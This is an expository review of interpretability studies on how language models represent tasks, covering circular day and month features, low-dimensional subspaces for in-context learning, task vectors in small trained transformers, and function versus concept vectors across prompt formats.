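Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for multi-dimensional features. Two dictionary directions could describe a circle, but most points would need both at once. Training penalises using several directions together, so the autoencoder is likely to learn many similar directions within the same plane instead. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the one for days of the week ranked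 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. At the token for the starting day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Two numbers, the coordinates in that plane, were therefore nearly enough to identify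 the starting day for the later layers.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because in Mistral 7B "very late" on a given day lay slightly closer to the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence against this. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation along it at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted activations about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The days still form a circle,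 but they behave like seven separate states, and the positions between them have no meaningful role. Being able to draw a smooth curve through the days doesn't show that the model uses those positions, because one can draw such a curve through any seven points.

### Months on a circle and the task of shifting them

A circle of months represents the items a task handles, while "three months later" is the task itself. A model could do this task by rotating the circle a quarter turn. January at (1, 0) would move to April at (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). July at (−1, 0) would move to October at (0, −1), a change of (1, −1). These changes are opposites, so adding the same vector in the circle's plane could not produce both.

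A model may have a circle without rotating it to compute the answer. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about what guessing would get. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which can do the task, uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 at around layer 18 and later converts 14 into February. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from month prompts into sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. At the last token, where this addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22–25.

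This fits with Engels and colleagues' intervention, which changed the starting day but not the method of counting forward. It does mean that we can't infer the procedure a model applies to items from the shape of their representation.

To study the geometry of a task, one has to vary the task and keep the inputs the same. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 30 tasks, "add k" for k from 1 to 30. The inputs were the numbers 1 to 100 in every task, so differences between the averaged vectors should reflect k. Llama-3-8B-instruct scored 87% with five examples. Todd and colleagues' method, which chooses ten attention heads, produced a vector that scored only 5%. Hu and colleagues instead optimised a weight for every head to select a set of heads, then narrowed that set to three. When the other selected heads contributed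 the same average for every k, so that only these three carried information about k, the vectors scored 79% on prompts without examples.

Within each of the three heads, the information about k occupied six dimensions. Four tracked the units digit of k, in patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and the other two changed slowly and tracked its size. The vectors for "add 3" and "add 13" should therefore agree in the first four dimensions and differ in the other two. Each task still has one vector, but the 30 vectors together occupy only six dimensions. Unrelated vectors would need 30, so the model does not give each value of k an independent direction. Feucht and colleagues found the same three periods in ordinary sums in Llama-3.1-8B, so the six dimensions may come from how these models represent numbers in general.

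A model trained on only one family of tasks can use fewer dimensions. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained two-layer transformers on "add k" and found that the task vectors fell almost entirely on one line, with k changing along it. In such a model, "add 3" and "add 5" differ in their position on the line, so a direction whose length we ignore would not tell them apart. For another family of tasks, predicting points on circles of different sizes, the task vectors lay in two dimensions.

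### One subspace for 34 relations

Numbers have an obvious order, which may make their tasks unusually easy to arrange in a few dimensions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small subspace behind factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. They start from a simplified setting in which a task is a vector w and the right output for an input x is w · x. The tasks in a family differ only within r dimensions, so

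w = Uβ

where the columns of U are r perpendicular directions that the whole family shares, and β is a list of r numbers that picks out one task. For a standard regression method, and under certain conditions on the inputs, they prove that the main error in inferring β from examples depends on r and not on the full length of w. The proof does not cover real transformers. It suggests looking for a small subspace of activations that carries most of what a model infers from examples.

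They looked for one in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. Each prompt had 12 examples, and each relation had 90 test queries. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompts and record the activation h at the last token of each, at layer 30 of 32.
2. Take the model's stored output vector y for the first token of each right answer.
3. Average the products hyᵀ over all prompts. The resulting matrix C records how activations and answers vary together.
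4. Split C into perpendicular directions by singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a strength σ. Starting from the strongest, keep the smallest number r for which (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (sum of all σ²) ≥ 0.98.

The main experiments gave 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. To test whether these dimensions matter, the group also ran each query with examples that did not follow a consistent relation, and then replaced part of the activation:

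h' = h(inconsistent) + P(h(consistent) − h(inconsistent))

Here P projects onto the subspace. If an activation had three numbers and the subspace covered the first two, inserting (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would give (4, 5, 3). The group repeated the test in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Llama-3-8B with prompts for translating English words into French or Spanish.

| Accuracy after replacing | Llama-3-8B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Llama-3-8B, French or Spanish |
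|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| The subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Consistent examples in the prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Size of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |

For facts in Llama-3-8B, the learned subspace restored 79% of the lost accuracy, and the other 4,023 dimensions restored none. The subspace's size alone cannot explain its effect. Attempts to switch the model from one relation to another succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task.

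The remaining dimensions also carry some information about the task. In another test, the group took the change that examples cause in the model's representation and added part of it to the representation of a prompt without examples. As the number of examples used to produce the change went from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% when the group added only the part outside the subspace, and from 51% to about 66% when it added only the part inside.

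Noise also reduced accuracy more inside the subspace than outside it. Random noise about twice as long as the activation reduced accuracy to just over 20% when confined to the subspace, but left it at roughly two thirds when confined to the remaining dimensions. However, noise of a given length is about seven times larger per dimension when spread over 73 dimensions than over 4,023. Noise in a random 73-dimensional subspace would be a fairer comparison, and Tang and colleagues report no such control for this test.

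### Where the number comes from

The number of directions depends on the cutoff, and 98% is a choice. Suppose five directions account for 80%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1% of the total. A cutoff of 90% keeps two of them, 95% keeps three and 98% keeps four, even though the model is the same. The count also depends on the amount of data. In Tang and colleagues' checks on facts in Llama-3-8B, it fell from 69 to 61 as they used more examples to estimate the subspace, probably because small samples leave noise that looks like extra directions. Varying the number of examples in the prompt gave 68 to 74. They conclude that the data support a fairly narrow range under this method, rather than one true number.

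Singular values reflect how strongly activations and answers vary together, not how much the activations affect the output. The 98% cutoff led to 79% recovery for facts but only 41% for the choice between French and Spanish. Feucht and colleagues instead trained a subspace so that replacing it changed the model's answer in the intended way. For the starting month and the size of the shift, eight dimensions worked best, but eight was also the most they tried, so the result partly reflects the range they tested. Counts can also rise with further study. Researchers first reported refusal, a broad behaviour, as one direction and later as several.

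A 73-dimensional subspace has only 1.8% of the full space's dimensions, so a random change to an activation would on average put 1.8% of its squared length there. But the subspace contains 73 perpendicular directions, and an activation can move along any one of them without moving along the others. To compare the subspace with a single task direction, we would need to know how much accuracy the strongest direction restores alone, then the strongest two, and so on, but Tang and colleagues report the effect only for subspaces chosen by the 98% rule.

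### What the dimensions might encode

A fixed vector takes one dimension, no matter how many components we divide it into. If the antonym task always added the same amounts along five directions, they would sum to a single vector that a researcher could inject. A task representation needs several dimensions only if that vector varies.

In Tang and colleagues' main estimate, both the relation and the query vary. If each relation had one fixed vector, 34 relations would span at most 34 dimensions, but the estimates are about twice that. The gap is larger in the language experiment, which has only two rules, French and Spanish. Their fixed vectors would span at most two dimensions, but the method found 92. Apart from noise, most of those dimensions must reflect differences between prompts that follow the same rule, most likely differences in the words themselves.

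Some of the subspace may encode answers instead of tasks. Tang and colleagues estimate it from the output vectors of the right answers, near the end of the network, and the activation they insert comes from a prompt with the same query. By layer 30 that activation may already contain "Paris", so inserting it would restore the right answer even if it carried nothing about capitals in general. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting their vectors after a dummy query, and Tikhonov and colleagues found that such vectors work best at layer 15 of the same model. The answer depends on the relation, so the relation must still affect what the subspace contains, but we can't infer from the subspace's number of dimensions how many the relation takes.

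Even a single task may need several dimensions if its representation varies between prompts. Tang and colleagues kept the query fixed and changed the examples. The activations within the subspace varied less as the number of examples grew, with most of the decrease between one and four examples. Some of the variation for one relation therefore comes from the choice of examples. The representation can also differ between parts of a long answer. In the car advertisements, each field had its own vector.

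The "add k" study separates these possibilities better because it averages over queries and changes only k. Applying the same design to the 34 relations, with a dummy query, would give the number of dimensions for the whole family of tasks, with most of the variation among answers removed. If that number were low, each task would still need an injection test, because vectors that fail to distinguish the tasks also span few dimensions. This could be true of the month vectors that triggered "a nearby month" whatever the shift.

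## When does training give a model task directions?

A language model's training text does not come with a list of tasks, so researchers cannot predict how many task vectors the model should have or where they should lie. Training small transformers on artificial data avoids this problem because researchers choose the tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) used such models in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* to find out which training data produce task vectors, and what a model does when its training data do not produce them.

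### Training on tasks that researchers chose

In each experiment the group fixed a set of tasks. To make a training sequence, they picked one task at random and generated tokens from it. The model never saw the task's name and learned only to predict what came next. There were four kinds of data:

- **Dice.** A task is a biased six-sided die, and a sequence is a series of rolls.
- **Regression.** A task is a list of six weights, w. The sequence alternates between an input x, which is a list of six random numbers, and an output y, which is w · x plus some noise.
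- **Markov chains.** A task is a 6 × 6 table that gives the probability of each next token for each current token.
- **Planted brackets.** A task is a balanced string of ten opening and ten closing brackets. The sequence consists of random digits, but at about a quarter of the positions the next bracket of the string takes the digit's place.

Regression comes closest to a precise task, because w determines the answer for each x apart from the noise, whereas a die has no input. The transformers had 6 layers (16 for regression) and activations of 128 numbers. Each took less than an hour to train on one graphics card, so the group could repeat the experiments with many sets of tasks.

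### Splitting an activation into task and token

With dice, regression and Markov chains, anyone who knows the task and the current token can ignore the rest of the sequence. A model that has read enough could therefore replace the whole sequence with a record of which task it is. Yan and colleagues turn this idea into four properties of the activation h at a given layer, where k is the task and s the current token:

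1. **Stability.** After a long context, h depends only on k and s. Two long series of rolls from the same die give nearly the same activation if both end in a 3.
2. **Decoupling.** The task and the token contribute separate vectors, so h ≈ μ + θₖ + νₛ. Here μ is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the task vector and νₛ is a vector for the token.
3. **Interpolation.** After a short context, the activation contains a mix of task vectors, h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K + νₛ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
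4. **Posterior alignment.** Each weight βₖ is close to the posterior probability of task k, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after the tokens so far.

The task vector θₖ is the average activation for task k after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. This resembles the mean-difference recipe, with the other tasks as part of the baseline. Subtracting the overall average makes the task vectors add up to zero, so the vectors for K tasks span at most K − 1 dimensions. For example, three task vectors are the corners of a triangle in a plane.

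Suppose a model has learned three dice and now reads the rolls 6, 6, 3. If each die was equally likely at the start, the posterior probabilities are as follows.

| | Die A | Die B | Die C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a six | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each other face | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Probability of rolling 6, 6, 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0064 | 0.0250 |
| Posterior probability | 0.054 | 0.193 | 0.753 |

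The last row divides each entry in the row above by that row's total, 0.0332. If all four properties hold, the activation after the third roll is

h ≈ μ + 0.054θ_A + 0.193θ_B + 0.753θ_C + ν₃

Before the first roll, each die has a weight of one third and the task part is zero, at the centre of the triangle. As the rolls accumulate, the task part moves towards the correct die's corner. The best prediction averages the dice's probabilities using their current weights. When the weights are 0.054, 0.193 and 0.753, the probability that the next roll is a six is 0.054 × 0.10 + 0.193 × 0.20 + 0.753 × 0.50 = 0.42.

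Markov chains are harder, because the next token depends on the pairing of a table with a current token. Adding a task vector to a token vector records both but does not look anything up. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers could do the rest, provided that, among other conditions, the task and token vectors are linearly independent. Their construction has one unit for every pair of a task k and a token a:

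unit(k, a) = [βₖ + (1 if the current token is a, otherwise 0) − 1]

The square brackets again set negative numbers to zero. Suppose there are three Markov chains with the same posterior weights as the dice, and the current token is 3. The unit for chain C and token 3 is 0.753 + 1 − 1 = 0.753. The unit for chain C and token 5 is zero, because 0.753 + 0 − 1 = −0.247 is negative. Each active unit's row of next-token probabilities is multiplied by the unit's value, and the sum of these rows is the correct mix.

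The answers are therefore stored in the weights of the later layers, not in the task vector. The proof shows that a transformer could work this way, but not whether training leads to this solution.

### How closely the small transformers fit

The group tested the properties on models trained on three tasks. They first measured how much of the variation in the activations remained after accounting for the task and the current token. They then measured how much of the explained variation came from the interaction between task and token, which is the part that depends on their particular pairing and can't be captured by adding a task vector to a token vector.

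| Training data | Unexplained variation | Share of explained variation due to interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.4–2.5% | At most 1.3% in any layer |
| Markov chains | 0.5–7.1% | Under 2% in the first three layers, then 12.5%, 42.0% and 51.2% |
| Regression | 4.0–8.4% | Under 1% in the middle layers, rising to 11.7% near the end |

Stability therefore holds well for all three, but decoupling fails in the late layers of the Markov and regression models, apparently because these layers are computing the prediction. When the group added the model's output scores to the formula for the Markov activations, the scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction. The dice model seems to differ because its next roll does not depend on the current one, so its prediction needs no interaction between task and token. In regression, the answer is the product of w and x, which cannot be written as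 a sum of separate terms for w and x.

In the Markov model, the task made its largest separate contribution in the third and fourth of the six layers. This may explain why task vectors work best when extracted from and injected into the middle layers of pretrained models, since by the last layers information about the task has largely merged with the prediction.

Tests of interpolation and posterior alignment also gave positive results. At the fourth layer of the Markov model, the fitted weights explained 98% of the variation in the true posterior probabilities, while weights fitted to random vectors of the same lengths explained 16%. The researchers also found the task vectors without knowing which sequence came from which task, by clustering activations that shared a current token, so the directions were not a product of the researchers' labels.

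To test whether the model uses these vectors, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the activation with a mix of them in random proportions. They then compared the model's output with the correct prediction for those proportions, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

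In controls on the Markov model, swapping two of the three task vectors gave a gap of 0.14, and putting all three in the wrong places gave a gap of 0.20. Both versions use the same plane as the correct one, so steering the model requires knowing which direction belongs to which task, not just finding the right subspace. Injecting only the most likely task instead of the mix left a gap of 0.09, so the model also responds to the proportions in the mix.

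This is better evidence than an accuracy score from a pretrained language model, because the group knew the correct output for every mix. But the models had only three tasks to distinguish and were trained on nothing else.

### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

A model that only mixes known tasks cannot handle an unfamiliar one, such as a die that always lands on 1. Of the three dice in the example, die A gives a 1 the highest probability, 0.18, so any mix of them gives a 1 a probability of at most 0.18.

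It is also possible to predict the next roll without recognising the die, by counting. If every possible die is equally likely beforehand, the probability of face a after t rolls is

P(a) = (nₐ + 1) / (t + 6)

where nₐ is the number of times a has come up. After 6, 6, 3 this gives (2 + 1) / (3 + 6) = 0.33 for another six, where the mix of known dice gave 0.42. After twenty 1s it gives 0.81 for another 1. For Markov chains the same approach means counting how often each token follows each other token, and for regression it means estimating w from the examples. Yan and colleagues call the use of known tasks "Bayesian task retrieval" and the use of such statistics "extrapolative task learning".

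To see whether a model adopts retrieval or learning, they trained models on sequences drawn 90% from three major tasks and 10% from a pool of between 0 and 1,024 minor tasks. They also tested the models on newly generated tasks. The models' predictions were closer to retrieval when there were few minor tasks, but with many minor tasks and enough training they came closer to learning, and the models did better on unfamiliar tasks.

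Adding minor tasks to a fixed 10% of the data also leaves fewer sequences for each one, so the group used Markov chains to separate the two factors. In their standard model, the change came at roughly 150 minor tasks. Reducing the length of the activations from 128 to 32 moved it to about 30 tasks, and increasing it to 512 moved it to about 390. When they instead kept each minor task's share of the data constant, the model was still retrieving tasks at 256, the largest number they could test. How often each task appears in training therefore matters more than the number of tasks.

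If language models behave similarly, they should learn a separate task vector for each task that is common in the training text, but would have to work out rare tasks from the examples in the prompt. Injection alone would not easily distinguish these cases, because an activation copied from a few-shot prompt could contain either a stored task vector or statistics about the examples.

### Why unfamiliar tasks need other dimensions

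In models trained on few tasks, a large part of the activation for an unfamiliar task lay in the plane of the three major task vectors, while almost none of it did in models trained on many tasks. The low overlap alone is weak evidence, because small subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. But the overlap started high during training and fell to the level expected by chance as the model learned to handle unfamiliar tasks.

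A theorem based on how many points fit into a space explains why the activations have to leave the plane. A die has five free probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others, so the predictions for all possible dice vary in five dimensions.

1. Choose a set of dice that all differ from one another by at least some minimum amount. Halving that amount makes room for about 2⁵ = 32 times as many dice.
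2. If the later layers respond smoothly to the activation, dice that need clearly different predictions must also have clearly different activations.
3. In a bounded part of a plane, halving the minimum distance makes room for only about 2² = 4 times as many points.
4. The number of dice soon exceeds the number of places in the plane, so some activations must lie outside it.

For predictions that vary in d dimensions and task vectors that span k, the theorem states that the greatest distance from the task vectors' subspace is at least

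(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

where δ is the model's prediction error, L measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the activation, and c and C are constants. The bound is useful when d is much larger than k. With d = 5 and k = 2 the last term is C/4.7, which may be large enough to leave no guarantee at all. The theorem also doesn't explain why the new directions are nearly perpendicular to the old ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that this arrangement limits interference between retrieval and learning, but they present it as a hypothesis.

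They then checked that the model depends on both subspaces. In one intervention, they removed the activation's component in the plane of the major task vectors. In the other, they searched the perpendicular dimensions for a small subspace that mattered for minor tasks and suppressed the activation there. The table gives the damage as a share of the benefit the model normally gets from context. At 100%, reading the sequence no longer helps, and above 100%, the predictions are worse than they would be without context.

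| Training data | Major-task plane removed: major tasks | Major-task plane removed: unfamiliar tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: major tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention destroyed most or all of one ability and left the other nearly intact. Suppressing random perpendicular directions reduced performance by only 2–3%. The group subtracted more than the activation's full component in the chosen perpendicular subspace, which reversed the component instead of just removing it. The figures in the last column may therefore overstate the effect of removal alone, but the pattern is clear in all three models. A linear formula could also recover the running statistics, such as how often each face had come up, from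 the perpendicular subspace.

The model therefore computes a position for each unfamiliar die in a subspace that all unfamiliar dice share, rather than storing a separate direction for each one.

### Which new tasks a model can learn

New tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks are an easy test of learning. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how far a new task can differ from the training tasks before a model fails. They also used regression, but their main results are proofs about a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Other researchers had already shown that task vectors can form in this simplified kind of transformer. Kwon, Xu and colleagues, however, use "task vectors" to mean the regression weights w, which are part of the data and not activations.

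In this setting, each training task has a weight vector w from one of several small subspaces that share some dimensions. Suppose w has four entries, and half of the training tasks use only the first and second while the other half use only the first and third. The trained network can still learn w = (0, 1, 1, 0) from examples, even though no training task used the second and third entries together, because this w is a combination of weight vectors that appeared in training. It can't learn w = (0, 0, 0, 1), because no training task used the fourth entry. For tasks in between, the error grows with the angle between w and the span of the training weight vectors.

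Diverse tasks also shortened training. In-context learning often shows no progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. In the group's analysis, the network spends most of this delay learning the dimensions that the tasks share, then learns the rest quickly. A network trained on two overlapping families of tasks therefore got past the delay sooner than one trained on a single family that covered the same dimensions. GPT-2 models trained from scratch on regression showed the same speed-up.

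The span of the training tasks can't be the only condition, however. Six regression tasks would normally be enough to span the six dimensions in Yan and colleagues' experiment, yet their models still relied on retrieval when there were few tasks. A model seems to need training tasks that cover the right dimensions and are varied enough that memorising them isn't worthwhile.

### Brackets that defeat a summary

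The planted brackets break the assumption behind all four properties. With the string "(())", a sequence might read

3 ( 5 0 ( 2 ) 4 1 )

To predict the next bracket, the model must track its position in the string. The last few tokens don't determine that position, because the same three brackets can occur near the beginning of a string and near its end.

Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on this data until its predictions were close to the best possible. They then measured how much of the variation in its activations remained after accounting for the task and the last three brackets. Almost all of it remained at positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, and almost none remained elsewhere. The number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the sequence, left 58–84% of the variation unexplained. The complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%, so the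 model appears to store the whole sequence instead of condensing it.

The activation never settles into a state that depends only on the task and a few recent tokens, so there is no task vector as Yan and colleagues define it. This is the clearest case of a model doing a task well without one. The difficulty arises when there is no limit to how far back the relevant information can lie. Dependence on more than one earlier token is not enough to cause it. In Markov chains where the next token depended on up to ten previous ones, all four properties still held when the group treated those tokens together as the current token.

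Some tasks in language models may be similar. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the vector taken at each comma of a multi-part answer worked only for the next part, as one would expect if the model's state has to change during the answer. Nobody has tested stability on those tasks, though. A lack of stability would not rule out injection altogether, because a vector could still start a procedure whose later steps depend on activations the model computes itself.

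### Twelve pretrained models

Natural language has no list of training tasks and no true posterior to compare with, so Yan and colleagues could only look for similar patterns. They studied 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating English to French. For each task, they made an unnatural variant, such as repeating the input word ("run" to "runrun"), capitalising its last letter or spelling the right answer backwards.

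As the number of examples grew, activations for the ordinary tasks moved towards the corresponding task vectors. In a comparison of five tasks, the task with the largest weight was the right one about as often as chance after one example, at least 97% of the time after four, and every time after twenty. By then the right task had an average weight of 0.94–0.96. For the unnatural variants, the largest weight was only 0.37–0.51. The task vectors accounted for most of the activation in a layer 41–71% of the way through each model, again near the middle.

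Gemma-3-4B was an exception. Its activations overlapped with the task vectors' subspace to a similar degree for ordinary tasks, unnatural tasks and ordinary prose. These activations share a large component whatever the text, so any overlap is hard to interpret.

In the other 11 models, activations for the unnatural variants stayed nearly perpendicular to the subspace, as they did for unfamiliar tasks in the small transformers. The variants may still have task vectors, since one of them was giving the first letter of a word, for which Nadaf had extracted fairly effective vectors. A task may lie outside the subspace only because it isn't one of the 12 that define it. A useful control would be to leave out a familiar task, such as naming capital cities, and test whether its activations also stay outside the span of the other 11 tasks.

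The group found a similar shift for a broad behaviour. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95. They call all their evidence from pretrained models observational because they did not intervene on the activations. Earlier injection experiments don't fill this gap, because they did not test whether pretrained models mix task vectors in proportion to a posterior or keep unfamiliar tasks in a separate subspace.

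### How often related words occur together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appear together in a model's training data. They compared these counts with how well a linear formula describes the relation inside the model. Lee and colleagues describe this as the only empirical study of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

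The formula is Hernandez and colleagues' o ≈ Ws + b, with s for the country and o for the capital. If it is right, one can calculate how to change the country's representation so that the model gives a different capital, o':

s' = s + W⁻¹(o' − o)

Putting s' into the formula gives Ws + b + (o' − o), which equals o'. Measuring how often this edit makes the model give the new answer tests whether the model uses the linear relation.

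Merullo and colleagues applied the test to OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, and found that its success had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pairs occurred together. Average success exceeded 90% for relations above the following thresholds:

| Model | Average number of times a pair occurs together |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 1,100 |
| OLMo-7B | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,400 |

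The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many occurrences as the larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo-7B, the relation from a country to its capital was linear, but the researchers found no linear form for the rarer relation from a company to its chief executive. Some rare relations were linear too, so the thresholds are not strict minimums.

These results concern a linear map. A relation could pass the test even if no fixed vector, added to every prompt, would make the model complete it. The model may also fail to learn rare facts at all, in which case there is no ability for a vector to trigger. Frequency is therefore a plausible condition for a relation to become linear, but it has not been shown to be a condition for a task to have its own direction.

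Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequent co-occurrence causes linearity, but *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why it might. The usual training objective penalises a model by −log P(correct next token). When an activation has too few dimensions to hold all the information that must pass through it, this objective favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a direction's priority depends on its commonness multiplied by its usefulness. In the general case, the result applies to a subspace, and individual features within it need not have their own directions. To test whether frequency alone can make a relation linear, researchers could train two models identically, except that one model's training data mentions each company alongside its chief executive several thousand more times.

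## Does the direction change when the same task is posed differently?

Yan and colleagues trained their small transformers on tasks that each came in one form, but in ordinary text a task can take many forms. Someone who wants the opposite of "salty" can give examples of opposites, write an instruction, offer four options or ask in French. If a direction represents the antonym task itself, all these prompts should produce it. If each kind of prompt produces a different direction, each direction represents something narrower, such as "give an antonym as one English word".

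Researchers can test this by comparing the directions of vectors from different kinds of prompt, or by injecting a vector from one kind of prompt into another to see if it still works. The two tests often give conflicting results.

### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, past tenses, and cause and effect. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English with four lettered options. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They built function vectors much as Todd and colleagues did, but chose the attention heads with the largest average effect across all three formats.

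Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the format affected the direction far more than the relation did. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own cluster when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter.

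These similarities do not rule out a shared task direction. Suppose every function vector has the form

v = 3f + t

where f depends only on the format, t depends only on the task, and all the f's and t's have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each v then has a squared length of 10. Two tasks in the same format have a cosine similarity of 9/10 = 0.9, while the same task in two formats has a similarity of 1/10 = 0.1. The vectors would cluster by format and look almost unrelated across formats, even though t is identical in both. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should reveal a shared direction, but this is true only if the shared part is large. One could check by subtracting each format's average over the seven relations before comparing the vectors.

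### Choosing heads by what they represent

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They scored each head in four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,050 prompts, 50 for each relation in each format, and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts use the same relation, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise.
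4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across all formats and differ from its outputs for plural prompts. The group calls the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

These heads are mostly different from the ones that make up function vectors. In each of the four models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-20 lists shared zero to four. The separation is weaker in longer lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists shared 28, while chance would give about ten.

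To compare how well the vectors steer, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of English-to-French translation. Without a vector, the models tended to translate the query. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the query "salty". Without the vector, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%.

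| Antonym vector | Extracted from | Largest increases in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 |
| Function vector | French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (the starts of French words for "sweet") |
| Function vector | English, multiple-choice | Opening bracket +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | English, open-ended | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
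| Concept vector | French, open-ended | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Concept vector | English, multiple-choice | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

This result comes from a single query, but averages over 100 prompts per relation showed a similar pattern. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. The function vectors encoded the answer format as well as the relation. For example, the multiple-choice vector mostly triggered the bracket that comes before an option's letter. Their effect on language was not very specific, since function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did.

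Concept vectors extracted from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely when the prompt was in Spanish, so the prompt still determined the language of the answer. This is close to what we would expect from a direction for the task itself. But concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They could only strengthen a relation that the prompt's examples had already introduced. Concept vectors, the best candidate for a format-independent task direction, therefore support the reading claim much better than the triggering claim.

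Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, much like the separate detection and execution directions found with sparse autoencoders. They also say the concept heads may be a redundant backup.

### Examples and instructions

A user can also pose a task without examples, by writing an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares function vectors extracted from such instructions with vectors extracted from examples. The researchers used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. For each task, they had a larger model write a pool of instructions and kept the five that worked best.

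Todd and colleagues had found the important heads with shuffled examples. One cannot shuffle an instruction in this way, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with one of three kinds of uninformative text:

- a string of tokens that the model found about as probable as the instruction
- a passage from Wikipedia of similar length and probability
- an instruction for a different task

They then scored the heads as Todd and colleagues had, averaged the scores over the three baselines, and summed the outputs of the top 20 heads.

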